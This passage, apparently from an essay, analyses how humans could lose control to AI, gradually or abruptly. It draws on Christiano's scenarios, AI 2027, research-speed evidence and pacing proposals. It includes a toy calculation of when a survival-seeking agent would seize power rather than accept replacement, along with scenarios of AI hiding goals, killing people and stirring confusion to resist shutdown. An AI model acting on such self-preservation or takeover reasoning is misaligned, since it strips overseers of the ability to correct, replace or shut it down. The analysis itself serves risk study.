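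| Gradual transfer, then a sudden break | Years, then days or weeks | Late | Probably before the break, once they depend too heavily on AI |
| Early break driven by AI research | Months to a few years | Early | Once AI is too capable for them to stop |

The first is the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### A slow loss with a sudden end

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), he describes a slow failure that could lead to a sudden one.

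In Christiano's slow failure, the problem is that AI is best at goals that people can easily measure. An automated police force might make citizens feel safer by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints, without preventing more crime. People could correct this for a while, for instance by surveying victims instead of counting complaints. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to correct without AI, and they would have to judge that AI by another measurable goal. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

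The sudden failure also requires AI systems that seek influence. At first, they gain it best by being useful, so they earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. As people automate more, they reach a point where they could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery first becomes impossible.

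Displacement might not involve any violence. Military leaders could give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would try to respond, but might need the same systems to do so.

Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and the sudden failure depends on this. He also points out that if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to do more.

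The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In a decisive risk, a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. That collapse can also be abrupt, but unlike Christiano's sudden failure, it does not require any AI that seeks influence.

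### How gradual change can make a seizure worthwhile

A gradual handover of authority could lead to a sudden seizure. In the earlier comparison, an agent that cares only about surviving attempts a seizure when *p*, its chance of success, is greater than *q*, its chance of surviving if it complies. Suppose people gradually give the agent more authority, so that *p* rises from 0.02 to 0.40. While nobody threatens the agent, *q* stays at 0.90 and it complies. If somebody then orders its replacement and *q* falls below 0.40, the agent attempts a seizure.

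| Situation | *p* | *q* | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has little authority | 0.02 | 0.90 | Complies |
| It has a lot of authority | 0.40 | 0.90 | Complies |
| It has a lot of authority and faces replacement | 0.40 | 0.10 | Attempts a seizure |
| It has little authority and faces replacement | 0.02 | 0.10 | Complies |

The agent's record stays perfect for years. The replacement order would have been safe at the start, but now it triggers an attempt. If *p* rose evenly over ten years, it would pass 0.10 after about two. An order to replace the agent would have been dangerous for the remaining eight years, and nobody could have known this from the agent's behaviour.

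A sudden rise in *p* could have the same effect. If a cyberattack disabled the systems people would use to stop the agent and raised *p* to 0.95, the agent would attempt a seizure even if nothing threatened it. Christiano describes a similar trigger.

An obvious precaution is to take back the agent's authority before replacing it. But the agent may guess what is coming. Suppose it learns that its authority will shrink until *p* is 0.02 again, and it thinks a replacement order will follow with probability *r*. If it waits, its chance of surviving is

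0.90 × (1 − *r*) + 0.10 × *r*

This is less than 0.40 when *r* is above 0.625, so an agent that estimates a higher probability of replacement than that would do better to act at once. If it expected to keep its authority, it could wait for the order and still have its 40% chance.

The company would be safer if it also raised *q*. If it could credibly promise to archive the agent, so that *q* stayed at 0.50 even after a replacement order, the agent would comply. In SURVAIVAL, agents facing restriction blocked people less often than agents facing deletion.

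These numbers are made up, and the 40% chance for one agent is probably the least realistic. Many agents acting together might have a better chance than any of them alone. Since most leading agents run on a few families of models, withdrawing one model could threaten thousands of them on the same day. But agents that care about their weights or their tasks may not see this as a threat. Experiments also have not shown that current agents weigh their chances in this way.

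### An early break driven by AI research

Authority might not take many years to build up if AI improved very quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes a company that automates coding in early 2027. Its AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further. The company has superintelligence by the end of the year.

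In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI hides goals of its own. People trust it and let it help run the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 it kills them with biological weapons. Even this fast scenario has a middle period in which people hand over control gradually. They make the decisive mistake in 2027, when they keep using an AI they have reason to distrust, but most of them would not notice an abrupt change until 2030.

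Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would move the period to roughly mid-2027 to late 2028. Without counting any help from AI, they expect slower growth in computing power and research staff to cause further delay.

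These revisions change the expected date of the transition more than how abrupt it would be. A transition that takes 18 months instead of 12 would still be very fast for a parliament or a court. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade only the run-up. Nobody has yet observed the most important part of the scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research until it reaches superintelligence.

Christiano now takes an early break very seriously. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying in a Toronto lecture that November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

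In an interview the same month (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers didn't slow down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nothing slows development.

The biggest change in his view since 2019 seems to be his estimate of how fast AI will improve. At that time he thought failure would probably not look like a sudden takeover by a powerful, malicious AI. But he added that he would expect something closer to that picture if AI improved fast enough, with the same problems playing out inside one AI company instead of across the world. His percentages are personal judgements, so the case for an early break depends heavily on how fast AI is actually improving.

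### Is AI research speeding itself up?

One sign would be AI becoming good at choosing research experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while one coding agent ran the experiments for all the models. Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts, using the best expert attempt at each task.

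The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could match them with less than half of the computing. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued for another year, the best model would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts.

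However, the same tests show no acceleration when Sherburn measures the models' final scores instead of their efficiency. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Each task also gave the model a fixed problem, so the tests did not measure whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

When AI speeds up one part of research, the whole process speeds up by less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent running experiments. If AI makes the experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the project takes about 7.7 weeks. Even if the experiments took no time, it would still take six. An early, abrupt change would require AI to speed up most of the other work as well.

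A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

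AI-assisted research is only one possible explanation for this striking change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Such a backlog can be used up only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this and thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

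Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

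Progress looks steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that the pace of improvement roughly doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

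Whether displacement is gradual or abrupt depends partly on whether AI progress speeds up once or keeps speeding up. If its speed doubles once, four years bring as much progress as eight did before. If its speed doubles at the start of every year, four years bring as much as 30 did before. A single doubling would make displacement come sooner, while repeated doublings could easily cause an early, abrupt change. The available measurements do not yet show which is happening, and METR's evaluators report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

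### What past forecasts got wrong

The measurements conflict, and forecasts have been unreliable too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

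This is a good reason to distrust anyone who rules out rapid progress because it sounds extreme. But Todd scored forecasts of how fast AI would progress, and people who underestimated that could still be right that a takeover is unlikely. Eighteen months is also a short period, and the errors were related, because one unexpectedly good year for AI would make many forecasts too low.

### How quickly the rest of the world can change

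Institutions usually change more slowly than AI test scores. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study reported by Ars Technica in October 2026 found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect similar delays in many industries. AI Forecast Ledger also relays a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. That could reflect slow adoption, though some customers may have chosen a competitor.

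Physical production is slower still. A better model can spread to millions of users in a day, but a power station or chip factory takes years to build. This makes it harder to imagine robots replacing nearly all manual workers within a year or two, even if AI research accelerates sharply. Until they did, AI would need people for repairs, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

Slow construction does much less to protect people's control over decisions. A company can give an agent authority over its accounts by changing a permission, without building anything. A takeover in Christiano's sense could also leave most people in their jobs for years while AI systems decided what they worked on. People might therefore lose authority abruptly and paid work gradually. The pattern could differ again for compute, because agents could seize existing data centres quickly but would need a long time to build more.

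### Could people slow it down?

Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for pacing. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would set common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. If this worked, it would divide a rapid transition into steps, with a chance to stop at each one.

AI models could still improve under a limit on loss alone. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and could use the pause to find better training methods. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that models with the same loss still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that two years of progress would take nearly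 four. The extra time would mainly help governments that were already writing rules.

A company might also be unable to stop on its own. Christiano told Patel that security at leading AI companies is too weak, so if a developer held back a powerful model, others could steal it or the methods for building it.

Stopping becomes even harder if AI systems resist. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power. The shutdown order would also cut *q* for every agent it covered. A government that wants to be able to give such an order therefore has good reason to practise on a small scale now, while *p* is still low.
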